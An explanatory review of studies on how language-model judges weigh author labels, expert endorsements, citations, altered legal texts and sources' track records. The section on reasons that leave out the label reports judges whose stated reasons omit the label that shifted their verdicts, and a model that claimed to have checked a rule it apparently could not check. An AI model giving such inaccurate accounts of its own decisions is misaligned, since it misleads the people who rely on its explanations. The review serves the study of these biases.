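Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. Below the texts, the prompt gave a one-sentence label for each, such as "written by a human expert in the field" or "generated by an unknown source". Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

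The researchers define the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but they calculated how much more often the model chose the first text when it had the favoured label. An earlier version of the study, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah's *The Silent Judge* (2025), gives the underlying figures. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed, a shift of 18 points. The answer labelled "expert" therefore won 59% of the comparisons, the average of 62% when it came first and 56% when it came second. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the 18-point figure, so the share of verdicts that changed could be higher than 18%.

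The shift was only 7 points when the label said "human author", compared with 18 when it said "expert". The human label also beat the language model label by 4 points, and the language model label beat the unknown source label by 4, so the order was expert, human, language model, unknown. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the last three the same way. The expert's first place, however, depends on GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs of factual answers, so part of the gap between the expert and human labels could be chance. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the expert's advantage came from trust in the expert and how much from distrust of an "unknown source".

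Other labels had larger effects. The table shows the shifts, in percentage points, when the models judged stories.

| Model | Human over language model | Written in 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |

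A preference for recent texts is partly sensible for factual answers, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but it makes much less sense for stories. GPT-4o's shift on factual answers was 30 points. Labels giving the author's gender or ethnicity had little effect, shifting verdicts by at most 6 and 8 points respectively, with no consistent direction.

### Reasons that leave out the label

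The study's second measure, the *cue acknowledgment rate*, is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label. It was never above 2% for labels naming a human or a language model as the source. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label.

A judge can give accurate reasons and still rarely mention the label, because the label doesn't decide most verdicts. But if the label decided 18 out of 100 verdicts, a judge that gave accurate reasons would mention it about 18 times. The gap between mentions and effect was much wider for Qwen3 235B, which mentioned the author's education in 13% of its reasons about stories, although that label shifted its choices by 74 points.

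If a model mentions a label in its reasons, that doesn't show the label affected its choice. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its choices shifted by only 3 points.

The prompt may partly explain why the models' explanations didn't mention the title. The judges had instructions to consider correctness and clarity, which are features of the content, and to give their choice before their reason. They were therefore explaining a choice they had already made. Many judging prompts have a similar format, and an explanation produced this way is poor evidence of what caused the verdict. To find out whether a title mattered, a user has to remove or swap it and ask again.

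A judge's reasons can depend on the author label even when they discuss only the content. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked judges which version of an anecdote better matched a given style, sometimes with the author labels reversed. Some versions were by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who retold the anecdote in many styles, and others were by language models. The researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, each pair from one model judging the same two texts under correct and reversed labels. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed the rules of the style, they favoured different texts in 30% of pairs. For arguments about clarity, the figure was only 9%.

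### Are people less impressed by names?

Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 556 people, who chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when its label was correct and 61.5% when the label credited Queneau, a difference of 13.7 points. Thirteen models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4, chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a difference of 34.3 points. The difference was larger for every model than for people.

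Queneau's fame was not the main cause of the models' preference, which was about as strong when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The experiment shows that models favour human authors more than people do, but it doesn't follow that distinguished authors also impress models more than they impress people.

A distinguished author's name can make human reviewers much more favorable to a paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's name.

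Models that review papers also favor prestigious authors and institutions. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated economics papers higher when they carried the names of top male economists or elite institutions than when they were anonymous. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini reviewed ten papers from a leading journal under invented author names. In every field, it gave lower quality scores when the author worked at one of two little-known state universities than when the author worked at Harvard or Stanford.

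The effect on decisions was small. Showing any author at all lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, and most differences in rejection between prestigious and less prestigious universities were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the laureate experiment, where many reviewers found the paper borderline. GPT-4o mini recommended rejecting only about 7% of the papers it reviewed, so a famous name could not have lowered that rate by much.

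### When a label changes more than trust

A label can also change how the judge interprets its task. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as vaccination and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. One condition named no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country or a language model.

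When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of writer and judge. It hardly changed when the source was given as "a person" or a language model. When the source was given as "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points on international politics, while the other two models' fell by less than 5.

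DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement that Taiwan should be recognised as an independent state at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support China's claim to the island. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the source became "a person from the USA".

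Germani and Spitale think the models judged these statements from the viewpoint they expected the person to hold, and doubt that hostility to a nationality is the cause. Their explanation fits the American healthcare example and the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese sources. But a mismatch between speaker and opinion is a poor reason to mark an argument down, and someone who contradicts their own government may even deserve extra credit for sincerity.

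Professional titles can have inconsistent effects too. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026), six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, ranked ten people by how well suited they were to checking the reliability of reports. All six put a professor or a prosecutor first. Lee then asked the models to mediate a dispute in which a professor and a student each accused the other of striking first. One had an official medical report of a bruise, and the other claimed to have a broken foot but had no documents.

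The models tended to protect the student when the student held the report, but mostly protected both parties equally when the professor held it. If the title simply added credibility, the report should have helped the professor at least as much as it helped the student. The models may have been allowing for the professor's greater power, as a human mediator might. The result comes from only one dispute, so it's hard to know how far it extends, but it shows that a judge that gives professors' claims more weight in one task won't necessarily favour professors in another.

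### Advice from a student or a physician

The effect of an expert's rank is clearest when the expert gives an answer without an argument. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with one sentence saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. They tried four ranks in each field, and the person endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one.

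The table shows the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, on one set of medical questions.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
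| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

Endorsements from higher-ranked people had more influence, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, with some irregularities. DeepSeek-R1 did worse when a first-year student, the lowest rank, endorsed the right answer than when nobody endorsed any answer. It seems to have treated the student's support as a sign that the answer was wrong, which is hard to justify unless first-year students do worse than guessing.

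Wrong advice from a physician also made DeepSeek-R1 more confident. The study measured confidence by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers and low when it strongly favours one. A wrong endorsement raised the model's entropy by 0.13 when it came from a first-year student, but lowered it by 0.26 when it came from a physician. With the physician's wrong endorsement, more than four in five of the model's answers were wrong.

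Models trained to reason were no more resistant to wrong expert advice than the others. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy fell 38 points from 70%, while that of Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary model, fell 23 points from 62%. Two of the four reasoning models scored below 28% on these questions even without an endorsement, little better than guessing. But the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities for the options, so the reasoning models couldn't write out their reasoning first. The results therefore show that training in reasoning doesn't prevent deference when a model answers immediately, but not whether it helps when the model works through the question first.

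Mammen and colleagues also found a sign that models link an expert's title with an expert's writing style. They compared a model's internal activity on unlabeled answers written like a professor's and like a high-school student's. When they subtracted the difference while the model answered medical questions, wrong endorsements from physicians did less damage. An argument that only sounds expert might therefore gain some of the credit a title brings, although the researchers didn't test this on model judges.

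### When deference is justified

Expertise is real evidence, and a model that ignored it would often do worse. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 54.3% and divides the rest equally among B, C and D, at about 15.2% each. A physician who is right on 90% of such questions chooses B. If B is correct, the physician had a 90% chance of choosing it. If A is correct, the chance of choosing B by mistake is a third of 10%, or 3.3%. The odds of B against A are therefore

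(0.152 × 0.90) / (0.543 × 0.033) ≈ 7.6.

The model should switch to B. Even if B turns out to be wrong, the switch was reasonable, because the model could not have told from the prompt that the endorsement was mistaken.

Endorsements from physicians raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points when the physicians were right and lowered it by 35.6 when they were wrong. Following them therefore improves accuracy if physicians are right more than 35.6/(38.1 + 35.6) = 48% of the time. Board-certified physicians have passed examinations of this kind, so they are probably right more often than that. Deference looks dangerous in the experiment partly because its physicians are wrong as often as they are right.

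This defence assumes that the physician is real, but anyone can type a title into an essay or a debate speech. Suppose only half the people who claim to be physicians are, and the others guess. The combined advice is then right 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 57.5% of the time, and the odds of B against A fall from 7.6 to about 1.1, which leaves little reason to switch. If a judge rewards unverified titles, writers also have a reason to invent them.

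Lai and colleagues include stock phrases such as "experts believe" in their definition of authority bias, so the expert doesn't have to be named. Authoritative wording can also raise the scores that judges give to incorrect mathematics.

In the endorsement experiment, the models changed their answers more on mathematics than on medicine. An expert's opinion should matter least in mathematics, because a reader who can follow the steps doesn't need to know who wrote them. But the models had to answer without working anything out, so they had some reason to defer. The same deference would be a bias in a judge that had a full solution to check.

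One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", a rule anyone can check. The English translation of his version obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases when it was correctly labeled, and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31. Models are poor at spotting individual letters, so they may have been unable to check the rule and relied on the label instead. But in some explanations they claimed to have checked it. GPT-4o mini, for example, praised the text for leaving out the letter "e".

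### Official texts that someone has altered

In law, an authority can settle a question instead of only offering evidence about it, since a statute determines what the rule is. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models use such texts. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. The models answered with no documents, with the official texts, and with versions that another model had altered, for example by changing a date, to imply a wrong answer. The prompt allowed them to disregard misleading material.

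| Model | No text | Official text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The models that were most accurate with the official texts were generally among the least accurate with the altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more inclined to rationalise false authority. A simpler explanation is that larger models follow the text more accurately, which leads them to the wrong answer built into an altered statute. A model that misses the change may still answer correctly.

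GPT-OSS 120B had answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory, so the altered texts made it abandon right answers on at least 49% of all the questions. Trusting the text is reasonable for a model that doesn't know the law and has no other copy, but a careful lawyer who noticed that the text conflicted with what they remembered would check another copy.

The researchers expected medicine to be different, because medical facts don't depend on an official text. GPT-OSS 120B did do better there, falling from 84% without any text to 55% with altered medical passages. But Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 87% to 19%, despite its strong medical knowledge. The experiment changed what the passages said but not who had supposedly issued them. To measure how much the official status contributed, researchers would need to show models the same altered passages as anonymous notes.

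## Do models use citations and a source's record as evidence?

A reader who can't check a claim directly can look at what it cites and how often its source has been right. In 2024, models seemed to make little use of citations. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) collected web pages that give conflicting answers to more than 200 questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, read one extract that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then answered the question from those extracts alone. An extract's win rate was how often the model's answer agreed with it.

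Extracts whose content was closest to the question won much more often with every model except GPT-4. The researchers then had another model edit the "yes" extracts, and compared each edit with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references made no difference or lowered the win rate, while adding an opening line that named the question raised it substantially.

Relevance deserves some weight, because a page about a different question can't settle the one being asked. But unlike a study that supports the claim, a line that only states the topic is not evidence.

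### Fake citations

Citations affect judges that choose the better of two answers. In one of the CALM tests, Ye and colleagues had a model add an invented reference to an answer. The six judges kept their original verdict in 66% to 87% of cases, compared with 86% to 93% when the answers were unchanged. ChatGPT's verdicts changed the most, while GPT-4-Turbo's were almost as stable as they were without the added reference. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books and quotations. In their explanations, the judges gave the citations as a reason for preferring an answer, whereas judges in the experiments on expert labels almost never mentioned the label.

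Newer judges have the same weakness. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, one right and one wrong, and had a model add fabricated studies and scholarly jargon to the wrong ones. The table shows how often three judges still chose the right answer. In the second condition, the prompt warned them about authority bias. In the third, they gave a verdict, checked it for bias and judged again.

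| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Checking its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma did about as well as random guessing. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges were right before the citations were added, but the questions don't seem to have been too hard. In another test with questions from the same collection, the judges chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time, even though the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. The citations and jargon therefore probably caused most of the errors, though the extra length may have contributed.

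Of the 106 errors Claude Opus 4.6 made with the ordinary prompt, the warning corrected 62 and the self-check corrected 28. In a typical failed self-check, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning may look more effective than it is, because only the wrong answers had citations. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would have scored just as well. To show that the warning makes judges more discerning, researchers would also have to attach genuine citations to right answers.

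These results are compatible with the 2024 finding because choosing an answer is a different task from rating a text. A model answering "yes" or "no" uses what each page says about the question, and a reference adds little to that. A model acting as a judge assesses the whole text, including its citations, which are usually a mark of careful writing. Wan and colleagues also asked their models to rate how convincing each extract was from 1 to 5. The ratings barely tracked which extracts' answers the models chose, so a model can rate one page as convincing and take its answer from another.

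The texts also differed in length, and one added reference stands out more in a short answer than in an extract of about 365 words.

### When a citation makes a model suspicious

A citation can also make a model less willing to accept a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or invented citations to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They used another model to check seven models' replies for factual errors.

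Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate of all seven models. The increase was 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. But adding one to a false claim lowered the error rates of the Claude, GPT and Llama models by 6.5 to 14 points. The simplest explanation for both results is that a citation made these three models more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it was true.

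Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini misjudged false claims more often, by up to 4.6 points, when the claims came with invented citations. This is consistent with the citations making the claims more credible to the models. The prestige of the cited journal made little difference for any model.

Some distrust of the citations was reasonable, because about half came from a different field from the claim. A medical paper, for example, is poor support for a claim about film history. But a poor citation doesn't make a true claim false, and even real citations raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models.

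### Citations in real comparisons

Outside such experiments, answers with more citations tend to differ in other ways too, such as length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tried to separate these differences using 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection in which researchers chose between two AI-written answers to a scientific question. Four open models judged the same pairs in both orders. One, Skywork-Critic 70B, was specially trained as a judge.

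The analysis used a regression, a formula that predicts the winner from several differences between the answers at once. It estimates how much the chance of winning changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. The regression also accounted for some AI systems writing better answers than others, and for preferences that can vary between subjects. The results are for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers.

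Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations and their diversity, which is higher when an answer cites more sources and spreads its citations more evenly among them. If a source accounts for a share *p* of the citations, it contributes −*p* log₂ *p* to the diversity score. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2. An answer that cites one source three times and another once also has four citations, but scores only 0.81.

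The table shows the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points.

| One standard deviation more | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −12.8 |

If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, people would choose the one with more diverse citations about 52% of the time, and models would choose it 55% to 58% of the time. People preferred fewer citations overall, perhaps because many references make a text tiring to read. The models differed on this, and Skywork penalized extra citations far more than people did.

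The people could open the cited sources, but the models could not. A wide range of sources may be a sign of thorough research, but a judge that can't open them can't check whether they support the answer. It can rely only on how the citations look and what it learned about the works in training.

In a second, much smaller collection of 169 comparisons, models did not favour diversity more than people did. Answers with one standard deviation more diversity were 11.7 points more likely to win with people, 8.8 with Gemma and 7.8 with Llama, with no clear link for the other two models. People were also 10.1 points less likely to prefer answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, while the models showed no comparable penalty. All these figures are correlations, so they don't prove that the citations caused the preferences.

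To test this directly, the researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each pair. Scrambling the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points, so the reference list does affect their judgments. Wrong past years lowered the preference more than future years, which are obviously impossible. The judges may have given more weight to whether a reference looked up to date than to whether it could be real. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, although it would stop a reader from finding the sources.

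### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which kinds of sources models believe when facts conflict. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Each table came from an invented source. The researchers measured how much adding the sources' names to the tables changed the probability of each answer.

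The models generally gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, and the least to individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Favoring institutions is a sensible default for a date of birth, because a civil registry is more likely than an anonymous user to have the correct date. It would work less well as a rule for all claims, since an individual can be an expert or a witness.

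Repetition could overturn this ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's. The same happened when two different users each supplied a copy. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy, the models still favoured the government's. Repeating the text therefore mattered more than the number of people behind it. It should matter less, because a second copy from the same person adds no evidence, whereas a second person may add some.

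Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way with and without repeated tables. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources.

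### Swapping two sources' records

A source's past accuracy is better evidence of its reliability than whether it is a newspaper or a person. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used 500 invented scenarios to test whether models take past accuracy into account.

In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. In separate requests, the researchers asked a model which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The swap would change the choice every time for a model that always follows the better record, an effect of 100 percentage points, and would have no effect on a model that ignores the records.

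The records should matter a great deal if there is nothing else to go on. Suppose the better observer says "upper" and the other says "lower". Taking the records at face value, the odds of "upper" against "lower" are

(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7 to 1.

The observer who is right half the time provides no useful information, so the best choice is to follow the other observer. The table shows the results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

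| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models nearly always identified the observer with the better record, but they ranged from ignoring that record completely to following it every time. Misidentifying the better observer doesn't explain why some models gave the record little weight. The record's effect on Qwen3.5-27B was 0.7 points, and it was the same when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which the model had identified the better observer both times.

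An effect of 0 is not necessarily a mistake, because the scenarios also included a trusted record of the situation earlier in the day, and a model could assume that the binder was still where it had been. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not label either choice as correct. Different settings may also have affected the results, since the Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran with their providers' own settings.

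When the researchers added a trusted check of the binder's current location, all six models were right at least 96% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show the differences in how they weigh uncertain evidence.

### Two observations or one observation twice

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. For example, a binder is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an observer who is right 7 times in 8 says it is in the upper cabinet. The odds that it is there are then 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. If a second, independent observer with the same record agrees, the odds rise to 7 × 7 = 49 to 1, or 98%. If a colleague only passes on the first observer's report, the odds stay at 7 to 1.

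Zhang and colleagues tested this by starting with a messenger who passed on one observation, then changing the setup in three steps. First, the same messenger repeated the observation. Next, a second messenger passed on the same observation in place of the repetition. Finally, the second messenger passed on a separate observation instead. The table shows how far each step moved the models' choices, in percentage points. Ideally, the first two steps would have no effect.

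| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

A messenger's repetition of an observation should make the report neither more nor less credible. GPT-5.4, which hardly used the observers' records, came closest to this ideal. Claude Opus 4.7 gave some credit to repetition alone. GPT-6 Sol, which used the records perfectly in the swap test, moved 23 points in the opposite direction.

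How much the independence of reports affected GPT-6 Sol's choices also depended on what other evidence it had. In a different set of scenarios, where the researchers varied the sources' records too, the records changed its choices by 94 points and the independence of the reports changed them by only 0.7. A model that responds to independent evidence in one situation may therefore not respond to it in another.

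### Getting a model to use what it knows

Zhang and colleagues next tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence, without adding any new facts. They inserted extra text just before the question, in four versions:

- irrelevant text of about the same length as the organised list below
- a plain restatement of the relevant facts, including the sources' records
- the same facts organised by source
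- the organised facts plus a general rule for weighing them

The rule was for the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. Repeated reports of the same evidence were not to count as separate support. The table shows the effect of swapping the records across all 500 scenarios, in percentage points.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
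|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models use the records more, and the rule had a greater effect. Organising the facts made little difference by itself. The smallest model still did not use the records, but the rule raised the effect of independent evidence on that model from 36 to 58 points.

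Not all the changes were improvements. Before any text was added, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by about 1 point. Repetition moved them 26 points in the opposite direction with the facts restated, and 17 points with the rule, even though the rule explicitly mentioned repetition.

A user could write this rule in advance, unlike the checklist for spotting fabricated statistics. But the researchers never tested it without the organised facts, which someone had already extracted from the scenario. In a real debate, the judge would have to find the speakers' sources and work out which were independent. The experiment also covered only three models from one family.

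### Knowing which source is better

The same model can ignore a source's record in one task and use it in another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models the records of two villagers who forecast a river's level. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave more credit to the better forecaster's new forecasts, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. The largest difference came from Qwen3.5-27B, whose choices about the binder had barely changed when the records were swapped. The results may differ partly because Guan let the models reason briefly and give a number, while Zhang and colleagues accepted only the letter of an answer.

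Five of the six models also gave the better river forecaster more credit for natural explanations of local events, such as a fever caused by goat pens, but hardly any more for explanations involving spirits. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about either, so a judge may be reasoning well if it counts a source's record only on the subject where the source earned it.

A model may say it trusts one source more and then favor the other when it judges. Schuster and colleagues asked the models they tested which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer was the reverse of the preference the models had shown when the sources gave conflicting facts. At the Mill Road meeting, a judge could correctly say that one speaker's traffic engineer has a better record than the other's, and still pick the winner as if the two engineers were equally reliable.

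## How do models weigh arguments from principle?

There is little direct evidence on this question. The best evidence comes from law, where model judges sided less often with arguments about a law's purpose than with arguments about its wording. But purpose is only a rough stand-in for abstract principle, and the purpose arguments may have lost because advocates used them when they had no stronger argument.

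An argument from principle applies a general rule to the case in dispute. At the Mill Road meeting, a resident could object that the state should not photograph people who have done nothing wrong. An opponent could reject the principle, deny that it applies to a camera that photographs only speeding cars, or argue that children's safety matters more.

Arguments from principle are hard to test because the principle itself contains no fact to check. Pradhan and Goley could give models an impossible confidence interval and see whether it lost influence, but a principle such as a right to privacy has no impossible version to use in the same test.

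### Text, precedent, system and purpose

Legal arguments are easier to sort. Suttle and Lillis, in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, use four types. Suppose a law allows cameras on "main roads", and two parties disagree about whether Mill Road is one:

- **Text.** Mill Road is a main road in the ordinary sense of the words.
- **Precedent.** A court has already ruled that a similar road was a main road.
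- **System.** The law on road repairs treats such roads as main roads, and the two laws should fit together.
- **Purpose.** The law exists to prevent injuries, so it should cover a road where cars hit children.

Arguments from purpose are the closest to arguments from principle because they appeal to what the law is for, not only to its wording. But this example is also about consequences, and a true principle, such as that nobody should be punished twice for the same act, can enter a case through a constitution's text or through precedent. A judge that discounts purpose therefore doesn't necessarily discount principle.

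Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one judge had dissented in each, which suggests the cases had no clear right answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 submissions of up to 300 words. In each trial, a model judge read the facts, the legal question and one submission for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The 20 model judges were mostly the same models set to different amounts of reasoning. They were deciding the case, not grading the submissions, so they could reject the better submission if they thought the law was against it.

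### Submissions built on purpose

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the first, last and main argument in every submission, and a logistic regression estimated how each label related to winning. A main argument from purpose had a coefficient of −0.438 relative to one from text, which multiplies the odds of winning by e^(−0.438) ≈ 0.65. A submission with an even chance of winning with a main argument from text would have a 39% chance with one from purpose.

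Adding the coefficients for the first, last and main arguments gives a combined coefficient for a submission that uses one type of argument throughout. For the purpose type, the sum is 0.106 − 0.121 − 0.438 = −0.453.

| Type of argument | Odds as main argument (text = 1) | Odds if used throughout (text = 1) | Chance of winning if used throughout (text = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.80 | 0.93 | 48% |
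| Precedent | 0.78 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Purpose | 0.65 | 0.64 | 39% |

Arguing mainly from purpose had a negative coefficient for 18 of the 20 judges. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about −0.80, which lowers a 50% chance to 31%.

Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may appeal to a law's purpose because their position is weak. If the wording clearly favours one side, that side's advocate will quote it, and the opponent will have to argue from what the law was meant to achieve. A judge that gave every type of argument equal weight would still rule more often against sides that appealed to purpose. The 15 cases had only 30 sides, and all the judges read the same pairs of submissions, so a few hopeless sides could produce the same pattern in nearly every judge.

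One sign of a real effect is that GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in only 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others. But GPT-5.1 may have won for other reasons, such as better legal analysis, in which case textual arguments look stronger partly because the best advocate used them more. Comparing submissions by the same advocate for the same side would deal with both problems.

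The labels are also uncertain. Claude's label for the main argument matched the human one in only half of 50 submissions, and the two human labellers agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.42. Random errors would usually hide a difference between argument types, but systematic errors could create one, for example if Claude tended to label vague arguments as "purpose".

Even a real preference for text might not be a bias, because the prompt told the judges to decide as a court in that country would, and courts give clear wording a lot of weight.

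### Order, one-sided arguments and human readers

The same experiments tested whether the judges could distinguish strong submissions from weak ones. They assigned each advocate to a side at random, so an advocate that won well over half its trials before a given judge must have been more persuasive to that judge. Averaged over all pairings, the better advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge.

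To test the effect of order, the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. In a third test, each judge first decided a case without arguments, then read only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite side. Sometimes the prompt also included the judge's earlier decision.

| Judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Winner changed when order was reversed | Changed its decision after a one-sided argument | Changed it when also shown its own decision |
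|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model run here with minimal reasoning, was swayed by most one-sided arguments. It seemed the hardest model to sway when it was shown both sides, probably because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger. Its reversals cancelled out, so it chose the first party 51% of the time.

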